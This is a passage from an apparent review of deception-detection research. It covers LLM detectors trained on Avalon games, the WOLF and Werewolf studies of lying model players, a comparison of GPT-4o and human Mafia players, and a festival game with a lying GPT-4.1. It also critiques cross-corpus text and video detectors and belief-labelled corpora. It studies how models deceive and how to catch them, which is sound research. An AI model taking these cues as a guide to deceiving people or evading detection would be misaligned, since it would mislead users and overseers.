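| Detector | Synthetic games: both named | Human games: both named | Human games: F1, all rounds |
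|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning prompt | 24.0% | 40.0% | 0.46 |
| Untrained, tactic prompt | 48.0% | 20.0% | 0.43 |
| Reasoning, imitation only | 36.0%, 38.7% | 46.7%, 40.0% | 0.58, 0.56 |
| Reasoning, original rewards | 33.3% | 30.0% | 0.57 |
| Reasoning, revised rewards | 64.0% | 40.0% | 0.60 |
| Tactics, imitation only | 52.0%, 48.0% | 35.0%, 45.0% | 0.53, 0.54 |
| Tactics, original rewards | 48.0% | 20.0% | 0.55 |
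| Tactics, revised rewards | 72.0% | 35.0% | 0.58 |
| Naming every candidate | 0% | 0% | 0.57 |

(The imitation-only rows have two figures because the researchers repeated that stage before each set of rewards. The reasoning figures are averages of three runs.)

On the human games, the trained detectors named both Evil players 20.0% to 46.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% and 20.0% for the untrained model under the two prompts. The revised rewards helped a lot on the synthetic games but not on the human ones, where the reasoning version stayed at 40.0% and the tactic version fell from 45.0% to 35.0%. That fall is a difference of only two games out of 20. Still, one would expect these results if the rewards mainly taught the model patterns specific to the synthetic corpus.

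Every trained detector still had a higher F1 over all rounds than the untrained model. Saad and colleagues conclude that training improves inference from round to round, but that the final verdict depends on the training method and the prompt.

### Why F1 rose when the final answers didn't improve

The untrained model named few suspects, averaging 1.17 per round with the reasoning prompt and 1.56 with the tactic prompt, so it missed most of the Evil players, with a recall of 37% or 38%. The trained detectors named between 2.1 and 3.1 suspects and had a recall of 58% to 70%. But the players they named were no more likely to be Evil, and with the reasoning prompt, precision fell from 63% to between 49% and 58%.

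Naming extra suspects can raise F1 but hurts the final score, because an answer with three names is always wrong. Reinforcement learning may have encouraged long lists, since one of the rewards was an F1 score that gave partial credit to answers with extra names. The tactic detector trained with the original rewards named an average of 3.1 suspects per round on the human games, and only half of its final answers contained exactly two names.

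The higher F1 means little, as the last row of the table shows. With two Evil players among five candidates, a program that accused everyone in every round would have a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.57. The trained detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.60.

Nearly all of the improvement from training comes in the first two rounds. In round one, the untrained model usually declined to accuse anyone and had an F1 of about 0.17, while the trained detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.53. By round three, the earliest round in which the final answer comes, the untrained model had reached 0.61 with either prompt, and only one of the eight trained configurations did clearly better.

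The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the training. The results above use a prompt that explains how to weigh the evidence and how many names to give. With a shorter prompt that left this out, the untrained model with the reasoning prompt succeeded in one human game instead of eight, and the trained detectors succeeded in one to six instead of four to eleven.

There is some sign that the training helped. With the longer prompt, the detectors trained only to imitate the traces succeeded in 8.5 games on average, compared with 6 for the untrained model. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of moving from synthetic to human dialogue, because the number of players, the roles and the voting rules also changed.

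Saad and colleagues' training method may also have limited the detectors' performance. During training, each prompt included the correct-looking traces from the previous two rounds, and copying the last trace's answer would have solved 18 of the 25 synthetic test games. In testing, the detectors had to rely on their own earlier reasoning, so an early mistake could carry through to the end.

Saad and colleagues didn't test whether the detectors work outside Avalon. They also acknowledge that the synthetic dialogue may lack the hesitations, changes of topic and emotional cues of human deception.

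### Having models label their own statements

In AVCORP the label comes before the statement, whereas in WOLF the speaking model privately labels its statement as deceptive or not after making it. If it labels the statement deceptive, it also classifies it as omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players separately judge the same statement. These two kinds of label resemble the sender and recipient labels in the Diplomacy dataset.

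Each game has two werewolves, four villagers, a seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player. If the labels tracked the werewolves' deception, werewolves should have many more deceptive statements than the other roles. They don't:

| Speaker | Statements | Marked deceptive by the speaker | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 | 76% |
| Seer | 61 | 45 | 74% |
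| Villager | 150 | 107 | 71% |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 | 69% |

An ordinary villager has almost nothing to hide, unlike a seer, who has good reason to hide what it knows from the werewolves. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers admit to hedging and cautious omissions. Many human players wouldn't call such behavior deception, and offering "omission" as a type of deception may lead a model to report it whenever it leaves something out. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that asking the models to assess themselves may also change how they play.

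The paper reports that the other players detected deception with a precision of about 72% and an accuracy of 52%. Flagging statements at random would achieve about the same precision, because about 73% of the statements in the table carry the deceptive label. Observers flagged werewolves' statements about 60% of the time and villagers' about 50%, but they were slightly more suspicious of the seer and the doctor than of the werewolves.

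The WOLF paper's figures also conflict. Its abstract reports 7,320 statements from 100 games, but the analysis covers 324 statements, which would be ten games at the reported average of 32.4 per game. Werewolves deceived in 31% of turns according to the abstract but 76% according to the table. WOLF is more useful as a design for collecting labels than as evidence of how often models deceive.

### Whether models hide better than people

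Kao and colleagues used the detector described in the section on Mafia to compare how well models and people deceive. They had ten copies of GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia, with rules based on those of the 28 human games. The models could choose when to speak, as people in a chat can. GPT-4-Turbo then tried to name the Mafia in both sets of transcripts. The researchers reasoned that Mafia who were harder to identify must have been better at deceiving.

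| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one Mafia player named | 52.27% | 58.62% |
| The same, by chance | 37.77% | 40.29% |
| Both named | 8.09% | 12.64% |
| The same, by chance | 2.20% | 2.64% |

The paper concludes that models deceive better than people in such games, but these results are too weak to support this. The gap in the first row is about six percentage points, which could easily arise by chance with 111 transcripts in one group and 87 in the other. There are also fewer separate games than transcripts, because each game appears up to four times, cut off after different days. The paper says the result holds regardless of the day, but on day four the detector found at least one Mafia player more often in GPT-4o games (seven of nine) than in human ones (five of eight).

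The transcripts also differ in length. The models averaged 110 words per message, compared with six for the human players. A GPT-4o game has about 30,000 words, compared with about 430 in a human game. Kao and colleagues argue that the extra length didn't confuse the detector, since it did better when it saw more days of a game. But later days also bring more votes and victims, so the improvement doesn't rule out that the length confused it.

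The human games start with a night, whereas the GPT-4o games start with a day. A reader of a human transcript can therefore rule out one more victim at the same point in the game. In a ten-player game, this raises the chance of a lucky guess by about four percentage points, which could explain much of the gap.

Even a large, reliable difference would be hard to interpret. The detector has to tell the Mafia from the bystanders, so it can fail either because the Mafia seem innocent or because the bystanders seem guilty. In one GPT-4o game, it flagged a bystander for "subtly suggesting" that other players were steering the conversation. Kao and colleagues see this as proof of how well the Mafia blended in, but it could equally mean that GPT-4o's bystanders sound suspicious.

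### Wolves and villagers in Chinese Werewolf

Kao and colleagues did not settle which cues give model players away. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for these cues in 150 games from an online competition in which 12 different models played Werewolf in Chinese. Each game has 12 players, some with special roles such as seer or witch. A seer is expected to report what its inspections found, so doing the job could be mistaken for a sign of honesty. Cui and colleagues therefore compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, which left 1,394 utterances from wolves and 1,791 from villagers.

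They counted words from 12 categories and adjusted for the model and the length of the utterance. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. They also referred more to themselves and to others, and used fewer aggressive words. These differences are small. For example, wolves used 0.074 more certainty words per 100 words, or roughly one extra in every 1,350.

Wolves also seemed more emotional by word count, but this depended on a single word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Without it, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002. Three human annotators, who rated 392 utterances without knowing the roles, also found the wolves more emotional, but their ratings barely correlated with the word counts (0.157), so the two methods were mostly measuring different things. The annotators' clearest finding was that wolves over-explained themselves, which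 they rated about 0.4 points higher for wolves on a scale from 0 to 3.

Cui and colleagues also asked five language models to identify whether a speaker was a wolf or a villager from a single utterance, after showing them two examples of each from the same speaker model. The models were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is better than most results on single messages from human games, but there is no human comparison for this version of Werewolf.

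Higher scores were possible, but Cui and colleagues give a good reason to distrust them. A classifier trained on short sequences of characters separated the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. The same method separated the special good roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although both groups are on the same side, so it was probably detecting what each role talks about.

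To test whether the role itself changes a model's language, one experiment gave six models the same point in a game and had each speak once as a villager and once as a wolf told to speak like a villager. The wolves' replies contained 0.164 more words of certainty per 100 words. Differences in the preceding public conversation can't explain this, because it was the same for both roles. But the instructions changed along with the role, so the effect could come from being told to imitate a villager. The labels don't mark individual statements as true or false.

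### Signs of lying in models and in people

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) adds another set of cues from a simpler game. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about an incident such as a hacked email account. One copy had to tell the truth, and the other was allowed to lie. Visitors could ask each copy up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off.

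The deceptive copy gave slightly shorter answers (71 words on average, against 75). It hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful copy, and asked three times as many questions back. A simple classifier that used these features and the number of ellipses picked the deceptive copy in 75.6% of 415 sessions, while the visitors picked it in 56.6%. The classifier had the advantage of learning from hundreds of other sessions with the same model and the same three stories. The deceptive copy's story also gave it a crime to hide, which may be why it was evasive.

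Some of these cues resemble those in human games, and others don't:

| Cue | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| References to others | Mafia players on Mafiascum use more third-person pronouns | Wolves refer more to others |
| Stressing sincerity | Words like "sincerely" are more common in Diplomacy lies | Wolves present themselves more as reliable and fair |
| References to oneself | Some researchers expect liars to say "I" less | Wolves refer more to themselves |
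| Length | Deceivers write more in some games and less in others | The deceptive copy of GPT-4.1 writes slightly less |

The comparison is loose because these studies differ in language, rules and how they measure each cue. Cui and colleagues can conclude little about speech length because the platform cut off every speech at 240 characters. Nobody has measured the same cues in people and models playing the same game.

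Similar cues could also have different causes in people and language models. Inventing a story is thought to tire people, but there is no obvious reason why it should tire a model. Models have learned from large amounts of human writing, which probably includes games of Mafia and advice on spotting liars. They may therefore write what people expect a liar to say, especially when a prompt asks for a clumsy deceiver, as some of AVCORP's prompts do. A detector trained on such dialogue could then learn a popular stereotype of lying.

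Models also differ from one another. In a supplementary test, Cui and colleagues trained word-based classifiers on utterances from one model at a time. The classifiers were 95.9% accurate on their training utterances, where high accuracy is easy to achieve, but only 52.7% accurate on utterances from other models playing the same game in the same language.

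## The UNIDECOR test of training on one dataset and testing on another

A detector can do well on its own dataset by learning things that have little to do with lying, such as the habits of particular players or the place names that come up in betrayals. Testing it on a different dataset, known as a cross-corpus test, should expose this, because such clues are useless there. Velutharambath and Klinger ran a large test of this kind using UNIDECOR (Unified Deception Corpus), their collection of 14 English datasets in one format. They compared the datasets' vocabulary and cues, then trained a detector on each dataset and tested it on all of them.

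### Fourteen datasets in one format

The collection has 164,085 texts. Five of the datasets contain reviews, two contain opinions, two contain transcripts of interviews or court testimony, and one contains single-sentence statements on any subject. The other four come from games:

| Dataset | Texts | Lie share | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | 17,289 | 5.1% | 25 |
| Mafiascum | 9,676 | 23.1% | 4,691 |
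| Bluff the Listener | 753 | 66.7% | 242 |
| Box of Lies | 501 | 79.8% | 12 |

Velutharambath and Klinger extracted 501 statements with a truth label from Box of Lies, about half as many as the 1,049 utterances that Soldner and colleagues counted, but don't explain the difference.

The labels share a format, but their meanings differ across datasets. "Deceptive" can describe a message whose sender meant to mislead, everything a Mafia player wrote in a game, or a remark on television that described an object inaccurately. The texts also differ in length, with an average Mafiascum document about 190 times as long as an average Diplomacy message. Mafiascum supplies about 67% of all the tokens in the collection.

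### Similar words in different games

Velutharambath and Klinger measured how similar two datasets are by counting how often each word and each three-character sequence occurs in each dataset, then calculating Spearman's correlation between the two sets of counts. The correlation is 1 if both datasets rank these items in the same order of frequency and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Pair of datasets | Similarity |
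|---|---|
| Hotel reviews and the Boulder review corpus | 0.89 |
| Two collections of book reviews | 0.87 |
| Two collections of opinions | 0.83 |
| Mafiascum and Diplomacy | 0.77 |
| Box of Lies and Mafiascum | 0.42 |
| Box of Lies and Diplomacy | 0.42 |

Mafiascum and Diplomacy are fairly similar, although their rules are quite different. In both, people type messages to each other over many days about whom to trust and whom to attack. Velutharambath and Klinger suggest that the language in Box of Lies differs because its players talk face to face. It may also differ because the transcripts contain only about 6,000 tokens, so their word frequencies are unreliable. Bluff the Listener is more like the reviews than like the other games, presumably because each panellist tells a story without interruption.

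"Game" is therefore not a very useful category for predicting transfer. The measure also doesn't take the labels into account. The same words can be equally common in two datasets even when liars in one do the opposite of liars in the other.

### Cues that change direction

That does happen. Velutharambath and Klinger used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns or words about thinking, along with two measures of how hard a text is to read. They correlated each measure with the labels, so that a positive number means the feature is more common in truthful texts and a negative number means it is more common in deceptive ones. Here are some of the results:

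| Cue | Diplomacy | Mafiascum | Box of Lies | Bluff the Listener | DecOp opinions | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.21 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| "I" | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| "You" | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| "She" and "he" | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Words about thinking | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.07 | −0.06 |

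Velutharambath and Klinger found no cue that worked consistently across datasets. True opinions in DecOp are longer than false ones, but invented stories in Bluff the Listener are longer than true ones. The word "I" is more common in deceptive texts in eight of the 14 datasets, although liars supposedly avoid it. Even between the two opinion datasets, which have very similar vocabulary, the pattern differs, with "I" associated with lying in DecOp (−0.30) but with honesty in the other (0.13). They suggest that cues vary because the goals and stakes of lying differ. How researchers collected the texts could matter too, especially for the hotel reviews, because the genuine and fake ones came from different websites.

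The correlations make Diplomacy's cues look weaker than they are, because a correlation with a yes-or-no label shrinks when one answer is rare. If half of the Diplomacy messages were lies, the same difference in length would give a correlation of about −0.22 instead of −0.10, as strong as the link between length and lying in Bluff the Listener. Velutharambath and Klinger list only measures whose correlations reach 0.15 in at least three datasets, which Diplomacy can hardly do when only 5% of its messages are lies. Mafiascum's cues are tiny, with no correlation stronger than 0.04 among the 18 listed measures, and adjusting for its share of lies would barely change that.

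### Reviews to reviews

For the main experiment, Velutharambath and Klinger used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with its default settings. They trained it on each dataset and tested it on all 14, which makes 196 combinations. When training and testing on the same dataset, they used ten-fold cross-validation so that the detector never trained on its test items. They scored each combination by lie F1.

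Most detectors did best on the dataset they were trained on. Detectors trained on other datasets did comparatively well when the material was similar. A detector trained on hotel reviews had a lie F1 of 0.76 on the Boulder corpus, which contains reviews of hotels and electrical appliances. A detector trained on the Boulder corpus scored 0.66 on the hotel reviews. Velutharambath and Klinger report the same pattern for the two collections of book reviews and for the two collections of opinions.

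The 0.76 may not be evidence of transfer, however, because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the Boulder corpus. Its table lists 1,041 of the 1,492 reviews as truthful and 451 as deceptive, but its text describes 451 as truthful and the rest as fake or deceptive. If the table is right, a program that called every review deceptive would have a lie F1 of 0.46, and 0.76 would be a good result. If the text is right, the same program would score 0.82, which is higher than the detector's score.

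The text is probably right. The corpus contains honest reviews, false reviews of products the writer knows, and invented reviews of products the writer doesn't know. If the three kinds are about equally common, a third of the reviews should be truthful. The score of 0.66 in the other direction also fits. Half of the hotel reviews are fake, so a detector that called them all deceptive would score 0.67, and one trained mostly on deceptive reviews might well do that.

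The result for book reviews has a different problem. Of the 236 reviews in the smaller collection, 62 are also in the larger one. Velutharambath and Klinger don't mention removing these before the cross-corpus test. If the duplicates weren't removed, a detector trained on the larger collection was trained on about a quarter of its test reviews, including their labels.

### Why a lie F1 of zero says little about transfer

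On Mafiascum and Diplomacy, the detectors had a lie F1 of zero even when they were trained on the same dataset. Their accuracies of 0.77 and 0.95 match the shares of truthful items. In Diplomacy, 16,402 of the 17,289 messages are truthful, so a program that always answers "truthful" has an accuracy of 0.949 but a lie F1 of zero, because it catches no lies. The same program has an accuracy of 0.769 on Mafiascum. RoBERTa evidently learned to answer "truthful" almost every time.

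Box of Lies has the opposite problem. If $p$ is the lie share, a program that always answers "lie" has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so its lie F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For Box of Lies, $p$ is 0.798 and the result is 0.89. Velutharambath and Klinger report exceptionally good scores on this dataset and attribute them to the large share of lies. The table shows what a program can score on each game without reading a word:

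| Dataset | Accuracy, always "truthful" | Lie F1, always "truthful" | Lie F1, always "lie" | Lie F1, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | 0.949 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Mafiascum | 0.769 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Bluff the Listener | 0.333 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Box of Lies | 0.202 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Any balanced dataset | 0.500 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Random guessing gets a lie F1 over six times as high on Box of Lies as on Diplomacy, so lie F1 can't show which game is easier to transfer to. It can also mislead when detectors are compared on a single balanced dataset. There, a detector that catches 60% of lies and wrongly flags 40% of truths has a lie F1 of 0.60, less than the 0.67 for calling everything a lie. On three datasets, a detector trained on another dataset slightly outscored the one trained on the dataset itself. Since all three are balanced, or nearly so, the higher-scoring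 detector may have done better only because it labeled more statements as lies.

The zeros are even harder to interpret. Researchers can't show that a detector fails to transfer until they show that it works on the kind of material it trained on. RoBERTa didn't detect any lies in Diplomacy after training on Diplomacy, so its failure on other datasets doesn't show whether lies in Diplomacy resemble other lies. The same applies to Mafiascum.

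### Why the detectors failed on their own games

One likely reason is the cut-off. A standard classifier answers "lie" only if it estimates that a lie is more probable than not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text $x$ is a lie are

$$\frac{P(\text{lie} \mid x)}{P(\text{truth} \mid x)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(x \mid \text{lie})}{P(x \mid \text{truth})}$$

In a balanced dataset, the first factor is 1, so a classifier with accurate probabilities would flag a message on the slightest evidence of lying. In Diplomacy, the factor is about 1/18.5, so the classifier would flag a message only if its wording were at least 18.5 times as likely in a lie as in a truth. In Mafiascum, the wording would have to be at least 3.3 times as likely, and lies in either game are rarely that obvious.

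A detector could therefore have learned something useful and still have a lie F1 of zero. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, would have shown whether the detector had learned anything useful. De Ruiter and Kachergis got an AUROC of 0.593 on Mafiascum with a much simpler model, so the documents contain some information about roles. Other detectors, such as the one Kuwar and colleagues designed for rare lies, also catch some of the lies in Diplomacy. Velutharambath and Klinger acknowledge that they didn't tune RoBERTa for each dataset, and suggest training it on extra copies of examples from the rarer class.

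The failure also occurs outside games. Velutharambath and Klinger report a lie F1 of zero for detectors trained on 118,125 online reviews. More than 16,000 of those reviews (14.1%) are deceptive, so a shortage of deceptive examples can't explain that result.

The average Mafiascum document is also too long for RoBERTa, which can process at most 512 tokens at once. RoBERTa's tokens are often only parts of words, so 512 of them cover at most about 11% of an average document of 4,691 tokens. Velutharambath and Klinger don't say how they handled longer texts. The usual method is to cut off everything after the limit, which here would leave only a player's opening posts. Early in a game, players have few votes or deaths to argue about, and a Mafia player may not yet have had much to lie about. De Ruiter and Kachergis got their best results from documents of at least 5,000 words, so cutting them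 would remove much of what makes this dataset useful.

### An early test across topics

A simpler experiment avoids these problems. In *The Lie Detector*, Mihalcea and Strapparava (2009) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to write about abortion, the death penalty and their best friend. For the first two topics, workers gave their real opinion and then argued for the opposite. For the third, they described their best friend and then described someone they couldn't stand as if that person were their best friend. Each topic has 100 true and 100 false texts, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

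Mihalcea and Strapparava trained two kinds of classifier on the words of these texts. The more accurate one was naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent:

| Topic tested | Trained on the same topic | Trained on the other two topics |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Death penalty | 67.4% | 58.7% |
| Best friend | 75.0% | 58.7% |
| Average | 70.8% | 59.8% |

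This is a real test of transfer because the classifier beats guessing by about 21 percentage points on the topics it was trained on. On other topics, its lead falls to about 10 points, even though it had roughly twice as many training texts. About half of its lead therefore depended on the topic.

Mihalcea and Strapparava conclude that the other half consists of clues to deception itself, but it could also come from the way they collected the texts. Everyone wrote the true text before the false one, so a classifier could learn to recognise signs of boredom. One of the opinion datasets in UNIDECOR covers the same three topics with the same kinds of task, and its true texts are noticeably longer than its false ones (a correlation of 0.22). Having half the workers write the false text first would help to separate the two explanations.

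Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when the topic changed, even though the writers, the website and the instructions stayed much the same. Going from a board game to a hotel review is a much larger change.

### Faces in a card game

In *Machine Learning-based Lie Detector applied to a Novel Annotated Game Dataset*, Rodriguez Diaz, Aspandi and colleagues (2021) tried to detect lies from people's faces during a card game called The Liar. Players put cards face down and say what number is on them. The next player either accepts the claim and adds more cards or turns the cards over to check. The first player to get rid of all their cards wins, so lying well is an advantage.

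The labels are unusually good. A second camera filmed each player's cards, so the researchers could check every statement against them. Small talk has no label, which avoids the main weakness of Box of Lies. The dataset has 417 statements, including 170 lies, and 15,566 images of the players' faces as they spoke.

The best detector classified 57.4% of the images correctly when tested on people it hadn't trained on. But 58.4% of the images show truthful statements, so always answering "truthful" would have been slightly more accurate. Together with these figures, the detector's F1 score of 0.58 for lies suggests that it flagged about 72% of the lying images and 53% of the truthful ones as lies, which would be slightly better than chance. Training and testing on the same person raised the average accuracy to 65%, but the results for individuals ranged from 25% to 98%.

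Rodriguez Diaz and colleagues also report a "cross-domain" test with two new tasks. In one, people drew a card and gave its real number or a false one. In the other, they completed sentences such as "My telephone number is" with true or false information. The detector's accuracy was about 43% on both test subjects.

For this test, Rodriguez Diaz and colleagues trained the detector on one person doing the two new tasks, then tested it on two other people doing the same tasks. They didn't train it on the card game, so the result isn't evidence of a failure to transfer from that game. The detector was right only 52% of the time even on the person it had trained on. The experiment therefore has the same flaw as the tests on Mafiascum and Diplomacy. It is also very small, since the figures for one subject fit a test of just 30 statements.

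### From courtrooms and laboratories to television

Researchers have tested transfer to and from games more often with video than with text. In *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on the courtroom clips, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D. In MU3D, people in a laboratory spoke honestly or dishonestly about people they liked and disliked. They used Box of Lies only for testing, because in many clips the face on screen didn't belong to the person speaking. After cleaning, 101 clips remained.

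| Dataset used for training | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on Box of Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Courtroom clips | 59.1% to 75.8% | 58.6% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 54.5% to 59.4% | 58.4% |
| MU3D | 53.3% to 57.6% | 56.3% |

The ranges cover different combinations of sound and video, while the averages cover seven detectors that each used sound or video alone. Detectors trained on laboratory data did about as well on the game show as on their own datasets, but only because they did poorly on both. Guo and colleagues don't report what share of the 101 clips are deceptive. They count 36 of the full rounds as deceptive and 29 as truthful. If the clips have the same proportion, always answering "deceptive" would be right 55% of the time.

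The best result on Box of Lies was 66.3%, from a detector trained on the audio from Bag-of-Lies. With 21 results on only 101 clips, chance alone would probably produce a best result about that high. Training on all three datasets at once didn't help either, and the average was 56.3%.

Only the detectors trained on the courtroom clips did much better on their own dataset than on others, and in those clips gender partly predicts who is lying. *Can lies be faked?* reports that, in a cleaned set of 110 clips, 65% of the women's clips are deceptive but only 21% of the men's. A program that labelled every woman deceptive and every man truthful would be right 70% of the time. In Box of Lies, men lie more often than women, so the same program would be right only about 43% of the time. If a detector relied on gender, its drop in accuracy could be mistaken for evidence that courtroom lies and game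 lies are very different, even though it had learned nothing about either. The court-trained detectors in Guo and colleagues' test can't have relied mainly on gender, because most of them scored well above 43% on Box of Lies. But gender may still explain some of their advantage on the courtroom clips.

*Can lies be faked?* also reports a test in the other direction, with training on Box of Lies and testing on the courtroom clips. Each round of the game had a single label, based on whether the description was true, which made the classes nearly equal in size. The detector, which used video without sound, was more accurate on the courtroom clips than on Box of Lies. Gender can't explain this, since a gender-based rule learned from the game would do badly in the courtroom.

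The result is hard to take as evidence that training on lies in games helps detect more serious ones, because adding the game clips to courtroom training data made a detector less accurate on courtroom clips. A detector that scores higher on a new dataset than on the one it was trained on may simply do poorly on the original. With 93 game clips and 110 courtroom clips, differences of several percentage points can also easily be due to chance.

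Two competitions have given many teams the same task. *SVC 2025* describes the first, in which 21 teams trained detectors on the courtroom clips and the two laboratory datasets. The organisers used Box of Lies for the first stage of testing, but they report results only for the second stage, whose data they don't name. The winner had an accuracy of 62.4% and an F1 of 0.44, while the runner-up had an accuracy of 60.4% and an F1 of 0.57. The organisers ranked teams by accuracy, so the winner may have gained its two percentage points by favouring the more common answer. *SVC 2026* describes the following year's competition, which added Box of Lies to the training data. Only one team had an accuracy above 60%.

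### How far accuracy usually falls

Loconte and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 24% of 6,136 text-based detectors on independent data. They estimate that testing on a different dataset lowers accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average, from 81.1% to 76.4%. That is less than half the drop Mihalcea and Strapparava found when they trained and tested on different topics, probably because many of the test datasets closely resemble the training data. Loconte and colleagues also cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance, for example when detectors trained on false opinions were tested on false intentions.

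The Deception Archive now makes a better test of games possible. It includes the four game datasets in UNIDECOR and the short Mafia games that Ibraheem and colleagues collected. It also keeps participant identifiers, so researchers can make sure the same person doesn't appear in both the training and test data. Borgese and colleagues, who created the archive, don't report any cross-corpus experiments.

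Researchers could train a detector on one of the two Mafia datasets and test it on the other without changing the basic game or the type of label. The main differences would be the players, the pace and the length of the texts. If a detector that worked on Mafiascum failed on the short games, a new kind of lie or label could not easily explain the failure. Clay and colleagues trained on Mafia and tested on Avalon, which changed both the game and the labelling method.

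## The DeFaBel corpora of arguments labelled by belief

The failures to transfer may have little to do with games. If written lies share no general signal, a detector will fail on new material whatever it trained on, and its success on its own dataset must come from something else. Velutharambath and colleagues (2025) argue for this explanation. They think detectors mostly learn artifacts, patterns created by how researchers collected the texts, such as the differences between the two websites that supplied the hotel reviews.

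In the three DeFaBel corpora (short for deception, factuality and belief), honest and deceptive writers do the same task.

### Two people who argue that the Earth is flat

In DeFaBel, participants argue that a statement is true and also say whether they believe it. An argument counts as deceptive if its writer reports not believing the statement.

Suppose two people both argue that the Earth is flat. The first believes it, so the argument is wrong but truthful. The second believes the Earth is round, so the same argument is deceptive. Whether the statement is true makes no difference to the label:

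| | Argues that the Earth is flat | Argues that the Earth is round |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes it is flat** | Truthful | Deceptive |
| **Believes it is round** | Deceptive | Truthful |

Two participants argued that an earthworm cut in half becomes two earthworms, but only one of them believed it. Another argued that camels store fat in their humps while firmly believing that they don't, so the text is labelled deceptive even though it is accurate.

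### Why the later corpora ask for beliefs twice

*Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024) describes the first corpus, which is in German. The researchers chose 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, asked 151 people what they believed, and kept the 30 questions on which beliefs varied most. Other participants then followed instructions such as "Convince me that eating watermelon seeds will cause indigestion" and reported their beliefs afterwards.

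The belief scale ran from 1 (strongly believe it is true) to 5 (strongly believe it is false), and any text whose writer answered 3 or more counted as deceptive. But the survey form explained 3 as having absolutely no idea. Someone who argues confidently without knowing whether a claim is true may be bluffing, but they aren't promoting a claim they believe is false. If the answers were evenly distributed, as Velutharambath and colleagues say, about a third of the "deceptive" texts come from people with no opinion.

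Asking for beliefs only after the writing could also cause texts to be mislabelled. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who argue against their own view may change it to match what they wrote. A participant who at first rejected the watermelon claim might partly believe it by the end, and their deceptive text would then be labelled truthful.

For the two later corpora, Velutharambath and colleagues therefore also asked participants about their beliefs before they wrote. Each participant saw five pairs of opposing statements and picked the statement they believed most strongly. They confirmed the choice and gave reasons for it, which should make them less likely to change their minds. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one against it, in random order, and rated their belief again. The paper doesn't report how many ratings changed, so it is hard to tell how serious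 the original problem was.

| Corpus | Truthful texts | Deceptive texts | Total | Beliefs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First German | 388 | 643 | 1,031 | After writing |
| Second German | 484 | 484 | 968 | Before and after |
| English | 402 | 402 | 804 | Before and after |

The later design removes several clues that may help detectors elsewhere. The same person writes both texts, on the same topic and with almost the same instructions. Because the order is random, a detector also can't succeed by relying on signs of boredom, as it could with the opinions that Mihalcea and Strapparava collected.

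The later design may be worse than the first at separating deception from falsehood, however. In the first corpus, 41% of truthful texts and 34% of deceptive ones support an accurate statement, so accuracy is a weak predictor of the label. In the later corpora, participants chose which of two versions of a statement they believed. If most of them chose the accurate version, most deceptive texts would argue for something false. The paper doesn't give the proportions.

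### Cues that barely register

*How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024) examined 128 cues in the first corpus. None correlated significantly with the labels after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, 13 did, compared with about six expected by chance, but all of these correlations were weaker than 0.1. The 2025 paper found no significant cues in the two later corpora either.

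For comparison, Velutharambath and colleagues measured the same kinds of cue in four English datasets. DecOp and a similar dataset contain true and false opinions, another contains single sentences on any subject, and the last contains people's real or invented plans for the coming week. Each dataset has some significant cues, but they differ between datasets. For example, a higher score for how "authentic" a text sounds is associated with honesty in the opinions but with deception in the single sentences.

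The strongest correlation is between the word "I" and honesty in DecOp, at 0.30. The UNIDECOR paper gives the same figure for DecOp with the opposite sign, so one of the two is probably a mistake. If the newer figure is right, the correlation for "I" has the same sign in both opinion datasets.

Counting significant cues also exaggerates the contrast between DeFaBel and the other datasets, because significance depends on sample size. A correlation of 0.09 isn't significant across the 804 texts in the English DeFaBel corpus, but a correlation of 0.04 is significant across 7,168 single sentences.

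Deceptive texts are slightly longer than truthful ones in all three DeFaBel corpora, with correlations of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09 between length and deception. The pooled correlation is about 0.07, which by a rough calculation would be significant even after correcting for all the cues in the paper. Length would still be nearly useless for detecting deception, since a random deceptive text would be longer than a random truthful one only about 54% of the time. The direction is also reversed in DecOp, where the truthful texts are longer.

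### How the detectors scored

Velutharambath and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on some topics from each dataset and tested them on others. Four feature-based classifiers used the cues, and a model related to BERT learned from the text. They also prompted four language models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini) to classify the test texts without training them for the task. The table shows the share of test texts each kind of detector classified correctly.

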